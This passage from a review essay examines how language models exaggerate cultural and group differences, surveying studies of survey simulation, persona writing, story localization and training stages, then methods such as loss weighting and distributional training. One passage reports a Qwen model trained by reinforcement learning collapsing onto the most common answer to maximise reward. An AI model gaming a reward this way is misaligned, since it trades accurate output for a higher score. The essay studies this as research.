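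Models can also be wrong when asked for percentages. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that many models put Kamala Harris's favourable ratings in the 2024 election campaign at 60 to 80 per cent or more, when polls showed an almost even split. This error was about the whole electorate, so a model's general bias can distort its estimate for a group even when it isn't contrasting that group with another.

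### What accuracy scores leave out

The largest of these tests measure the size of a model's errors but not their direction. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 data sets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and tested 45 models on them. A perfect match with people's answers scores 100, and giving every option the same share scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Scores rose with model size. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding, because a model can estimate a population better and still get the gaps between its groups wrong.

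The leading models did worse when asked about a specific group than about the population as a whole. The score fell by 9.9 points when people were described by how religious they were, 5.0 when described by their politics, and 1.2 when described by gender. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ most, so these drops are probably larger than usual. Either caricaturing the group or ignoring it could produce them.

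*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score for 59 countries. Models matched people in richer and more technologically advanced countries more closely, and preference training did not systematically improve the match. A weak match for a poorer country could mean that the model answered as a Westerner would or that it exaggerated how un-Western the country is. Developers would have to correct these two errors in opposite directions.

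### What residents consider important

A model could estimate every survey answer correctly and still emphasise the wrong things about a country. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked residents of nine countries which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture mattered most to them. A model sorted the replies into categories. Buildings and other physical spaces made up 45 per cent of mentions on average, customs 14 per cent and food 7 per cent, though food reached 14 per cent in France. The researchers then collected 425 descriptions of each country's culture from each of three models.

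The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less closely GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Haiku's priorities matched those of its residents. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend. All three models made almost the same errors (correlations above 0.97), giving too much weight to some cultural markers and too little to social life and values.

The counting method may have produced some of this agreement. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues recorded only whether a description mentioned each of 11 categories. A long description that mentioned all 11 would give each category 9 per cent, even if most of the text were about temples. Buildings would then fall far below residents' 45 per cent, whichever model wrote the description. A topic can also be important without being common, so these results can't show that a model overestimates how many people follow a custom.

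### Why the cause remains unknown

None of these studies tested what happens when developers choose training data for distinctiveness. Most compare finished models with surveys, so they can show that a model exaggerates a difference but not which stage of its training caused it. The model could have learned the exaggeration from its original training text, since people exaggerate group differences and presumably do so in some of what they write. Later training or the instruction to play a role could also have added to it.

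Jeoung and colleagues have a little evidence about later training, from comparing Llama 2 before and after training on human feedback, a form of preference training. On the nine seven-point issues, the real gap between the parties was 1.13 points. The model's average gap was 1.6 points before this training and 2.15 after, so it already exaggerated the gap and then exaggerated it more. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models before and after training to follow instructions, and found that this training improved estimates by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but made them worse where opinion is most divided. Jian and colleagues varied the data, comparing models given further training in particular languages, or on preferences labelled by people or by AI. But they measured accuracy rather than exaggeration, and none of the data was chosen for distinctiveness.

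The results still matter for training data about distinctive traits because models often write that data. In CAReDiO and CultureSPA, a model plays members of a culture and the developers select from its answers. GPT-5.6 Terra was also role-playing when it reversed the age gap in loneliness. Suppose a developer used its answers to build a training set about older Italians. Loneliness is distinctive of the young in the survey but of the old in the role-played answers. Selecting for distinctiveness would therefore favour the lonely answers, and the trained model would learn an exaggerated form of a difference that is reversed in real life.

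## Studies of how models write about cultures, and of the text they learn from

A model that answers survey questions accurately can still caricature a culture in free text, which is also the form of CAReDiO's training examples.

### Comparing a simulated person with a neutral one

Cheng and colleagues built CoMPosT, an early test for caricature in free text. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of people, such as a Black person, a woman or a conservative, with 100 responses for each pairing of person and topic. For comparison, they also had GPT-4 write about each topic as just "a person", and write as a member of each group without being given a topic.

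The test has two steps. First, a classifier tries to tell the group member's text from the neutral person's text on the same topic. If it can't, the text isn't a caricature. Second, the researchers find the words that most distinguish the group's topic-free text from the neutral text, and build a scale of meaning that runs from one set of words to the other. The exaggeration score is

(position of the text − position of the neutral text) ÷ (position of the topic-free text − position of the neutral text).

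A score of 0 means the text resembles a neutral person's answer, and 1 means it reads as if the writer had ignored the topic and written only about belonging to the group. For example, when GPT-4 wrote comments on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, they were mostly about identity.

In the interviews, the classifier was right more than 95 per cent of the time for every group. In the forum comments, the exaggeration score was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than narrow ones. These results are for GPT-4 in 2023 and may not hold for current models.

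The method also involves no real people, a limit that newer models don't remove. The score resembles the exaggeration coefficient, but it is measured from the model's neutral text instead of from the truth about the group. If nonbinary people do bring up identity more often than others, an accurate simulation would score above 0. The test can also miss a stereotype. When GPT-4 was asked to write as a woman and given no topic, it praised a new vacuum cleaner for making housework easier, yet its simulated women had some of the lowest scores.

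### Insiders' answers and outsiders' imitations

Wang and colleagues compared language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered as members of the same groups, 100 times per question. The researchers used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to group members' own answers or to outsiders' imitations.

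When asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, their answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and in just over half for women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision, but in only 15 for White people. The comparisons aren't independent, because they apply several measures to the same answers. When judging whether a message was toxic, the models showed no such tendency.

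Outsiders sometimes imitate a group well, so an answer that resembles an outsider's imitation isn't necessarily a caricature. But some of the answers fit the definition. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. Poor sight distinguishes the group, but it has little to do with most people's opinions on immigration.

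The models' answers also varied less than real people's for nearly every group, on nearly every measure. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible answer categories. Many simulated non-binary people complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they". Even at a temperature of 1.4, when GPT-4's output was random enough to include nonsense, its answers varied less in meaning than people's.

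Wang and colleagues argue that the models resemble outsiders because of their training text. People seldom state their identity when they write, so text that names a group is often by someone outside it. To test this, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, since a name often appears next to its owner's writing. This usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, but it helped less for White men and women. The result supports the explanation, but a name is also a weaker hint than a label, so the models may simply have played the role less strongly.

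### Stories for 193 nationalities

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, asked five models to write children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote 120,625 stories in English. A classifier used to identify the nationality scored 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-4o mini's stories, compared with 0.005 for guessing.

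The researchers next masked the words most strongly associated with each nationality, which included names like Arjun and Haruto, local sports and foods. They measured association by comparing how often a word appears in one nationality's stories with how often it appears in all the stories, a measure closely related to the likelihood ratio. Once they had masked the top 11 per cent of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than guessing. For the other models, this took between 9 and 17 per cent. Masking random words lowered the classifier's score more slowly.

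Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert cultural words into a generic story. The masking test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the classifier was trained on unmasked stories. A name like Arjun identifies an Indian story so easily that the classifier could do well in training while learning little about plots. If so, it would fail on masked stories even if their plots differed. Training a new classifier on the masked stories would be a fairer test.

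They also measured how much wording the stories shared. One measure is the longest stretch of text that two stories have in common, as a fraction of their length. The other is the number of four-word sequences that appear in both stories, divided by the number that appear in either.

| GPT-4o mini's stories on the same topic | Shared four-word sequences, original | Shared four-word sequences, masked |
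|---|---|---|
| For different nationalities | 1.61% | 2.06% |
| For the same nationality | 2.17% | 2.47% |

After masking, stories for different nationalities shared 83 per cent as much wording as stories for the same one, up from 74 per cent. Masking random words instead produced less similarity, so the shared mask alone doesn't explain the increase. Stories for all 193 nationalities included the phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a local name. In stories for 58 nationalities, a child loved to play something, such as baseball for Americans, cricket for Indians and hockey for Canadians. One school in the South Korean stories was named after the hanbok, a traditional form of dress.

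But two stories for the same nationality share only about 2 per cent of their four-word sequences, and stories with the same plot can use entirely different words, so these measures reveal little about plots.

Finally, Bhatt and colleagues checked the distinctive words against SeeGULL, a data set of stereotypes, using only the stereotypes that at least one rater from the region had recognised. In GPT-4o mini's stories, the share of distinctive words on this list was highest for Australia, at 1.9 per cent. This doesn't mean that the stories are nearly free of stereotypes, because personal names and cities are highly distinctive but wouldn't appear on such a list.

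For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the words that did match were offensive on average. These averages may rest on very few words. The ten highest are all multiples of a third, as they would be if each came from a single word rated by three people.

The stories probably have similar plots across groups but make heavy use of details distinctive to each group. Whether those details amount to caricature depends on how often local authors use them in their stories, which Bhatt and colleagues didn't measure.

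### What naming a country does to a model's writing

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested whether naming a country makes a model's writing more stereotyped. They gave models the same prompts in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Naming the country can make answers much more accurate. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. On questions with one Turkish and one American option, Gemma 2 9B chose the Turkish one 56 per cent of the time without the added sentence and 91 per cent with it.

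The improvement came with drawbacks in open-ended writing. Veselovsky and colleagues used 24 prompts, such as one for a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each. Naming the country made the responses more alike in all five models they tested, although the change in GPT-4o was small enough that it could be due to chance. They also had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses, and it rated the ones written with the country named as more stereotyped.

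Some of the extra similarity is unavoidable, because stories that share a setting have more in common. The judge may also have counted any local detail as a stereotype. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consult people from these cultures and recommend that future studies do so.

They also tried *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. They calculated the average difference in activity between prompts that named the country and prompts that didn't, then added this difference to the model's activity. For Gemma's Turkish responses, the similarity score was 0.396 with no country, 0.434 with the country named and 0.411 with steering. The judge rated steered text as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than text from prompts that named the country.

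However, steering also had a weaker effect on the two-option questions, where Gemma chose the Turkish answer only 70 per cent of the time. Part of the drop in stereotyping may therefore come from a weaker push towards Turkey. To rule this out, researchers could compare the two methods at settings where they produce the same number of correct local answers.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that naming a country can move a model's output towards the attitudes that surveys measure there or towards what people say about the country. When Jeripity Venkata collected advice from three models, stating the user's country had a large effect on all of them. Switching to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. For Japanese users, naming the country may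 have produced advice based on old stereotypes instead of current attitudes.

### What writers leave out

Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers already assume, so what they write about a country isn't a random sample of life there. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called the gap between how often things happen and how often writers mention them *reporting bias*. For example, writers mention murder more often than blinking.

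Writers' tendency to mention what strikes them as unusual could distort training text in much the same way as deliberate selection for distinctiveness. Suppose writers mention answer C half the time they encounter it, but A and B only a tenth of the time. For every 100 members of G, the text would then contain 6 As, 3 Bs and 5 Cs. C would make up 36 per cent of the answers in the text, although its true share is 10 per cent. Selection in proportion to the likelihood ratio gave almost the same result, 38 per cent. The two distortions multiply, so a developer who applied that selection to this text would raise C's share to 75 per cent.

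Writers differ in what they find unusual. Suppose 90 per cent of G take off their shoes indoors and 5 per cent of people outside G do. A visitor to G would probably mention the custom, while a member of G writing for other members wouldn't think to. Visitors' accounts would then overrepresent the custom and local writing would underrepresent it. Reporting bias therefore doesn't always lead to caricature. It should do so most in text that names the culture and addresses outsiders, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation of why their models resembled outsiders.

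These percentages are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure because text doesn't record what its authors left out. Captioned photographs partly solve this problem, since a photograph usually shows whether someone looks like a man or a woman even if the caption doesn't mention it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used captioned images to study Stable Diffusion, an image model with public training data. In training images of mechanics, captions stated the person's gender for 68 per cent of the images showing women and 30 per cent of those showing men. Across 62 occupations, captions were less likely to specify that someone was female in occupations where women were more common.

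This habit made the model look more biased than its data. Seshadri and colleagues measured *amplification* as how much further the generated images were from an even split between men and women than the training images were. Their prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender.

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
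| Any image whose caption mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those whose captions don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only those whose captions most resemble the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

In Seshadri and colleagues' study, for example, women appeared in 25 per cent of the training images of engineers but only 10 per cent of the generated ones. However, women also appeared in 10 per cent of the training images whose captions didn't state gender. The model had learned what an image looks like when the caption just says "engineer". When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, little amplification remained. They excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the training and generated images, so their averages don't cover such reversals.

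A prompt that names a culture could make a model seem to add exaggeration that was already in its training text. Text containing the word "Korean" is more likely to discuss distinctively Korean things than a diary or shopping list from Seoul is. A model that mentions hanbok too often for a realistic Korean story may therefore be matching the text that contains the word "Korean". To find out whether a model adds exaggeration of its own, researchers should compare its output with training text that names the country in a similar way. Even if the two match, users would still get an exaggerated picture of Korean life.

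### How much culture reaches the later stages of training

After learning from general text, most models are fine-tuned on instructions, and often also trained on preferences and reasoning. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had a language model label whether each of 5.6 million examples from different training stages contained cultural material. This material ranged from foods and holidays to social norms and preferences.

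| Stage | Data set | Examples with cultural material |
|---|---|---|
| General text | CulturaX | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Training in reasoning | OpenThoughts | Under 1% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in the share of examples with cultural content across the stages of training, although the share was larger in the preference data than in the instructions. The share fell partly because later stages contain more mathematics and code. About 42 per cent of the labelled Dolci examples were mathematical, and few of those had any cultural content. But the share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it fell from 88 per cent of the general text to 49 per cent of the instructions and 36 per cent of the preference data.

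The method probably makes the drop look larger than it is. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents in the general text but only the users' side of later examples, and a long web page is more likely to mention a culture than a one-line question. They also sampled 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and up to 10,000 in each other language, which gives smaller languages much more weight than they have in the full data set. But they labelled many translation requests as cultural whatever the text was about, which raises the figures for instructions.

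A shortage of cultural examples could leave a model's earlier associations in place or make the few remaining examples more influential, but it doesn't by itself cause caricature. The labels record whether an example mentions a culture, not whether it describes something typical or distinctive. They show that factual knowledge and general references, such as food and holidays, make up most of the cultural material at every stage. Such examples can teach a model what a festival is without teaching it how many people celebrate it.

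Sahu and colleagues also tested two ways of using their labels. Fine-tuning a finished model on only the cultural examples raised its score on a test of social norms by just 0.2 points, and lowered its scores on everyday cultural knowledge and mathematics by 0.8 and 5 points. When they instead trained a base model on all the data with labels attached, it scored 8 points higher on social norms than the same model trained without labels, but its score on everyday knowledge fell by 1 point. The two experiments started from different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the second shows that developers can improve some cultural scores without discarding ordinary examples.

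### The lean towards Japan

Some evidence links a cultural bias to a particular stage of training. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions such as "What values shape family life?" and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models to choose a place and answer briefly. The models most often chose a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, Japan was the most frequent choice for five models and tied for first with the United States in one other. In English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers.

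The researchers then compared models before and after the later stages of training, using only English questions. The untrained *base* versions, which had learned only from general text, spread their choices fairly evenly, while the finished versions concentrated on the United States and Japan. For the OLMo models, the developers had also released an intermediate version that had been through fine-tuning but not preference training. The table shows how evenly each version spread its choices, on a scale where 1 means it chose every country it named equally often.

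| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the change happened during fine-tuning, and later training did little to reverse it. The comparison is imperfect because base models only continue text, so the researchers had to reword their questions as unfinished sentences. Fine-tuning might also have strengthened an existing preference, since the base models mentioned Japan fairly often. But if that were all it did, the models should have named fewer countries afterwards, and all of the OLMo models named more.

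The number of examples about each country doesn't explain the lean. Sahu and colleagues' fine-tuning data, Dolci Instruct, comes from the developers of OLMo 3, and India was the most common country in its cultural examples. However, they labelled only the users' prompts, so their counts wouldn't show whether the answers often use Japan as an example.

Other studies find a lean towards Britain and the United States instead. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models that received no information about the user chose British or American options about 35 per cent of the time, although these were only two of 12 cultures. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of responses to prompts that named no culture were closest to one of these two countries. These results are compatible with the lean towards Japan because the tasks differ. A model may treat Anglo-American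 habits as normal when nobody mentions culture, and pick Japan when asked for an example of a culture. That would fit Japan's reputation for being distinctive, though Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted the places that models mentioned, but didn't examine what the models wrote about them. A model could mention Japan often and still describe it accurately, so these counts don't show whether models caricature the cultures they mention.

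### Inherited from text or added later

The case that models inherit caricature from their training text is stronger for the content of stereotypes. General text contains outsiders' descriptions and favours the unusual, so a model could caricature a culture by reproducing that text accurately. The experiment with names gives some support to this, and the image study shows that apparent amplification can largely disappear when researchers compare like with like.

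Later training seems to affect how often a model relies on what it has already learned, since the OLMo models' choices of country became more concentrated after fine-tuning. But that doesn't show that later training exaggerates a culture's traits. The two explanations are also compatible, because fine-tuning that rewards vivid cultural detail could make a model use inherited stereotypes more often without teaching it new ones. Jeoung and colleagues found that Llama 2 exaggerated party differences both before and after training on human feedback, which fits either explanation.

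If the general text is already distorted, avoiding distinctive examples during fine-tuning won't be enough to make a model accurate.

Researchers can examine the OLMo models at each stage of training, so they could use them to separate exaggeration inherited from the training text from exaggeration added later. They could choose customs whose prevalence has been measured in surveys, and count how often each version mentions them in accounts of ordinary people's lives in a named country. They could make the same count in training text that names the country. If the base model's rate already matched the text's and both exceeded the survey figures, the model would have inherited the error from the text. Any further rise after fine-tuning would come from the later training.

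## Training methods that keep trait frequencies accurate

Developers who fine-tune a model control how often each answer appears in the data they add, though they can't change the text the model first learned from. Several methods could keep those frequencies close to the real ones, or restore them after selection has distorted them.

### Choosing questions but not answers

The simplest method is to choose questions that cultures answer differently and train on people's unaltered answers, so each answer is as common in the training data as it was among the people surveyed.

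*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* selects questions partly in this way. Its rubric requires a question to score at least 4 each for cultural distinctiveness, importance to people's values and plausibility in real life. The topic must also receive broad attention in the culture, which should exclude topics few residents care about. But selecting questions carefully won't help if someone then writes one characteristic answer to each.

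Suh and colleagues kept the questions the same to test how much the answers matter. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on the opinions of 22 American groups, then compared each copy's predictions with the groups' real answers. They measured the difference by *Wasserstein distance*, which is zero for a perfect match and otherwise equals the amount of probability that has to move between the options multiplied by how far it has to move.

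| Answers in the training data | Distance on new Pew questions | Distance on a different survey |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Each group's most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 answers per question, in the true proportions | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 answers per question, in the true proportions | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| The exact shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on the most common answers alone achieved only about a seventh of the possible improvement on the Pew questions and a third on the other survey. This method favoured typical answers rather than distinctive ones, but the result shows that the frequencies in the data matter even when the questions are the same.

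American groups disagree strongly on the Pew questions in the test, but Suh and colleagues didn't choose the training questions for disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer trains only on divisive questions.

This method needs answers from a large enough sample of real people. In a random sample of 100 members of G, the number who give answer C could easily range from 5 to 15.

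### Weighting the selected answers

A developer who has already selected answers for distinctiveness can undo the effect by weighting each answer's training loss by the inverse of its chance of selection. Survey statisticians have corrected uneven samples this way since the 1950s. In the running example, selecting answers in proportion to their likelihood ratios raised C's share of the data to 37.6 per cent, and dividing each answer's loss by its ratio reverses this increase.

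| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the selected data (%) | 39.8 | 22.6 | 37.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.88 | 1 | 5 |
| Share divided by ratio | 45.1 | 22.6 | 7.5 |
| Rescaled to add up to 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The correction works even if the likelihood ratios are wrong, because selecting answers with a mistaken ratio and then dividing by the same ratio cancels the mistake. But the developer needs a record of each example's chance of selection. Without one, the correction depends on an estimate. Suppose C's true frequency outside G is 2 per cent, and the developer estimates it by surveying 100 people there. By chance, the survey might find C in one person or in four. The estimated ratio would then be 10 or 2.5, and the corrected share of C would be 5 or 18 per cent instead of 10.

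Weights can't restore an answer that selection has removed. If the developer kept only Cs, the data are 100 per cent C whatever weight each one has. If selection removed only the As, leaving 75 per cent B and 25 per cent C, the weights change nothing, because B and C are still in their true proportions to each other. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) therefore requires every example to have some chance of inclusion. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that when selection ignores some examples, the weighted loss is wrong by exactly what those examples would have contributed. When the As are missing, the loss doesn't penalise the model for giving A zero probability.

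Farquhar and colleagues suggest making some of the selections at random. For instance, a developer could keep every C and a random 5 per cent of the other answers. From 600 As, 300 Bs and 100 Cs, that would leave about 30 As, 15 Bs and 100 Cs, with weights of 20, 20 and 1. The weights restore the true shares on average, but any one data set could differ from them considerably. A draw might easily contain 25 or 35 As, which would count as 500 or 700 instead of 600.

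The shares of rare answers are the least accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 people gave a fourth answer with a low likelihood ratio, there would be a 60 per cent chance that none of their answers were kept. If exactly one were kept, its weight of 20 would double the answer's share from 1 to 2 per cent.

A standard formula for how much information weighted data contain, which *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) applies to tests of language models, is

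(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

It gives about 55 for the 145 answers in this example, and 200 for the 266 answers kept by the milder selection in the table. So the correction wastes a larger share of the data when a developer selects more strongly for distinctiveness.

Capping the largest weights makes the results steadier but brings back some of the distortion. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* found this trade-off in 1,000 simulated sets of survival data. In the running example, a cap of 5 would leave C at 31 per cent.

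Importance weights can also lose their effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, counting errors on one animal up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. The weights mattered early in training but made almost no difference after many passes through the data. Once a network can label every training image correctly, it has no errors left to trade off. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases.

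The weights on training examples might stop mattering if a large model memorises every example, which it could do when each one is a unique essay or comes with its own detailed profile. This should be less of a problem with survey answers, because a model can't fit everyone perfectly when people give different answers to the same question.

Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting for selection helped a simple linear model but either made no difference to image-recognition networks or made them slightly worse. Their method chose which images to label without seeing the labels, which is closer to choosing questions than to choosing answers, so this result isn't a good reason to leave selected answers uncorrected.

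Even perfect weights can only restore the frequencies in the data the developer selected from. Language models wrote every answer in CARDSet, Yao and colleagues' data set, so weighting could at best recover how often those models produce each answer. Weighting also can't correct for customs that writers never mentioned.

### Training on whole distributions

A developer who knows the true share of a group that gives each answer can train the model on those shares directly. The prompt names the group and gives a question with lettered options, and the loss compares the model's probability for each letter with the share of people who chose that option. For G, a single example with the target 60/30/10 replaces 100 separate answers.

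Suh and colleagues trained four models this way on 3,229 Pew questions. On new Pew questions, training reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's answers from 0.138–0.173 with the best prompts to 0.094–0.106. Giving every option the same probability would produce a distance of 0.178. Two samples of the same population differ by about 0.031, so training removed a good part of the avoidable error but left much of it. The gains were similar on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

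The models also improved for groups they hadn't trained on. Suh and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7B closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap between the prompted model's score and the 0.031-type limit for the trained groups, and 45 per cent for age groups, which were absent from the training data. More data helped, but with diminishing returns, as a quarter of the questions and answers produced about three quarters of the improvement.

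*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* addresses culture more directly. It trained seven models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries and tested them on new countries, new questions or both. As a control, it replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

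| Test | Before training | After, wrong country named | After, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

The model improved on every test, but mostly by learning how people in general answer surveys. Naming the wrong country still produced about three quarters of the gain on familiar questions, and nearly nine tenths of it for familiar countries on new questions. The answers of all seven models, trained or not, varied less between countries than real people's answers do. The main danger of this method therefore seems to be that it understates differences between groups rather than caricaturing them, although an average could hide particular traits that a model exaggerates.

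Developers also have to choose the training objective carefully. Ziaei tried to teach a Qwen model the spread of opinion through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The reward for each answer was the share of people in the country who gave it, so always giving the most common answer earned a higher average reward than reproducing the true shares. The model's accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 per cent, but the spread of its answers fell from 73 to 21 per cent of the human spread. The loss that Suh and colleagues used avoids this problem because it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares.

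It is uncertain whether this method works outside surveys. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on the American public's answers to Pew questions. On new questions, the distance between the model's answers and people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, and training on one topic, such as the pandemic, nearly always helped with others, such as trust in institutions. But when the trained model wrote freely about subjects including the death penalty and universal healthcare, Jo saw no difference from the original model's writing. If that holds for cultures, a model could learn accurate survey answers and still write the same stereotyped stories. The trained model also did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

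Jo then tried training on short written answers, using questions from *Family Feud*, an American game show whose contestants guess what 100 people said. When asked to name something people read besides books, for example, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. On new questions, training reduced the share of probability in the wrong place by only 7 percentage points, to 67 per cent. The model's general knowledge improved this time, but about a third of its stories broke off early, and its jokes regularly had no punchline.

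Surveys are expensive, so a method that didn't need them would be valuable. Suh and colleagues tested one, Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on text from different communities. Its distance on the Pew questions was 0.285, which was worse than the result of giving every option the same probability.

### Covering many valid answers

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained models to produce the full range of valid answers to prompts that have no fixed list of options. Each training example describes a source, such as a survey respondent, and then lists several of its outputs in random order. The model learns to predict these outputs. For the first one, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the source might plausibly produce. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, for instance to infer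 what a particular person believes.

Sorensen and colleagues used data from more than 40 sources and tested three models on sources they hadn't seen. The trained models matched the true distribution better than the original base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The improvement over ordinary chat models was much larger. On GlobalOpinionQA, the chat version of Gemma had an error score of 0.270, the base version 0.094 and the trained version 0.077. Applying the method to finished chat models worked about as well on average as applying it to base models, so a developer could use it to restore variety to a model that had lost it.

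The trained Gemma model also gave more varied answers than the chat version. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, it gave 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the chat version. However, the trained models generally did worse than chat models on standard tests and often ignored precise instructions, such as a request to answer in five words.

A model can cover every answer and still give some the wrong weight. If it gave A, B and C a third each, it would cover all of G's views but more than triple C's share. Sorensen and colleagues measure coverage and accuracy separately for this reason. Their accuracy scores are averages, so they don't show whether the gaps between countries came out too wide or too narrow. If someone had selected the listed outputs for distinctiveness, the model would learn the inflated frequencies.

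Similar methods exist for preference training. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) estimates how common each belief is in a group, then trains the model to prefer the answers that fit each belief. For G, this would mean learning separately what the holders of A, B and C prefer, then combining those preferences in proportions of 60, 30 and 10. In experiments with synthetic opinions and real film reviews, ordinary DPO failed to match the intended proportions, while the new method steadily reduced the error.

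The developer has to know which belief or group each preference belongs to. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) tries to avoid this requirement by inferring the proportions from everyone's pooled choices, but it describes a closely related problem as ill-conditioned, meaning small errors in the data can greatly change the result.

### Mixing in questions on which cultures agree

With any of these methods, a model can learn accurate shares for the questions in the training set and still predict that two cultures differ on everything. Including questions on which the cultures agree should counteract this. But if the model could not distinguish the two kinds of question, it would average the gaps. If G and not-G differed by 30 points on half the questions and not at all on the rest, it would estimate a 15-point gap on every question.

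No published experiment seems to have tested this remedy on cultural data. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) looks for consensus between cultures, but its instructions for writing fine-tuning data are to state each culture's stance with no moderation. Xu and colleagues' control used answers that stayed the same when they named a country. Those were the model's default answers rather than views that surveys show the countries share, so the control doesn't test the remedy.

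Suh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a model can learn real differences between groups even when it also trains on questions that don't divide them. Their training questions probably include many on which American groups agree, yet their models improved on questions that divide those groups. To find out whether the questions on which groups agree also keep a model from learning false differences, researchers would have to train another model without those questions.

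The method takes little work because surveys already contain such questions. Deciding how many to include is harder. A random sample of a survey's questions would at least show the model how often the two cultures differ on that survey, though whoever wrote the survey may have favoured divisive subjects.

### What surveys and frequencies leave out

Surveys leave out much of a culture, and they also contain errors. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually put C between 8 and 12 per cent. That error is small compared with the 28 points that selection added in the running example, and a larger sample would reduce it. But a larger sample wouldn't help if people conceal what they think. Some respondents may be unwilling to admit that they think wife-beating is justifiable, and a model trained on their answers would learn the understated figure. A test based on the same survey would then make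 the model look accurate when it wasn't.

The best approach is to use several sources. Diaries of how people spend their time can show how common a custom is, and researchers can use a second survey to check a model trained on the first. Surveys still won't fully describe a culture, but a model that writes about a culture will mention each custom at some rate anyway, so rejecting surveys doesn't remove the need for frequencies.

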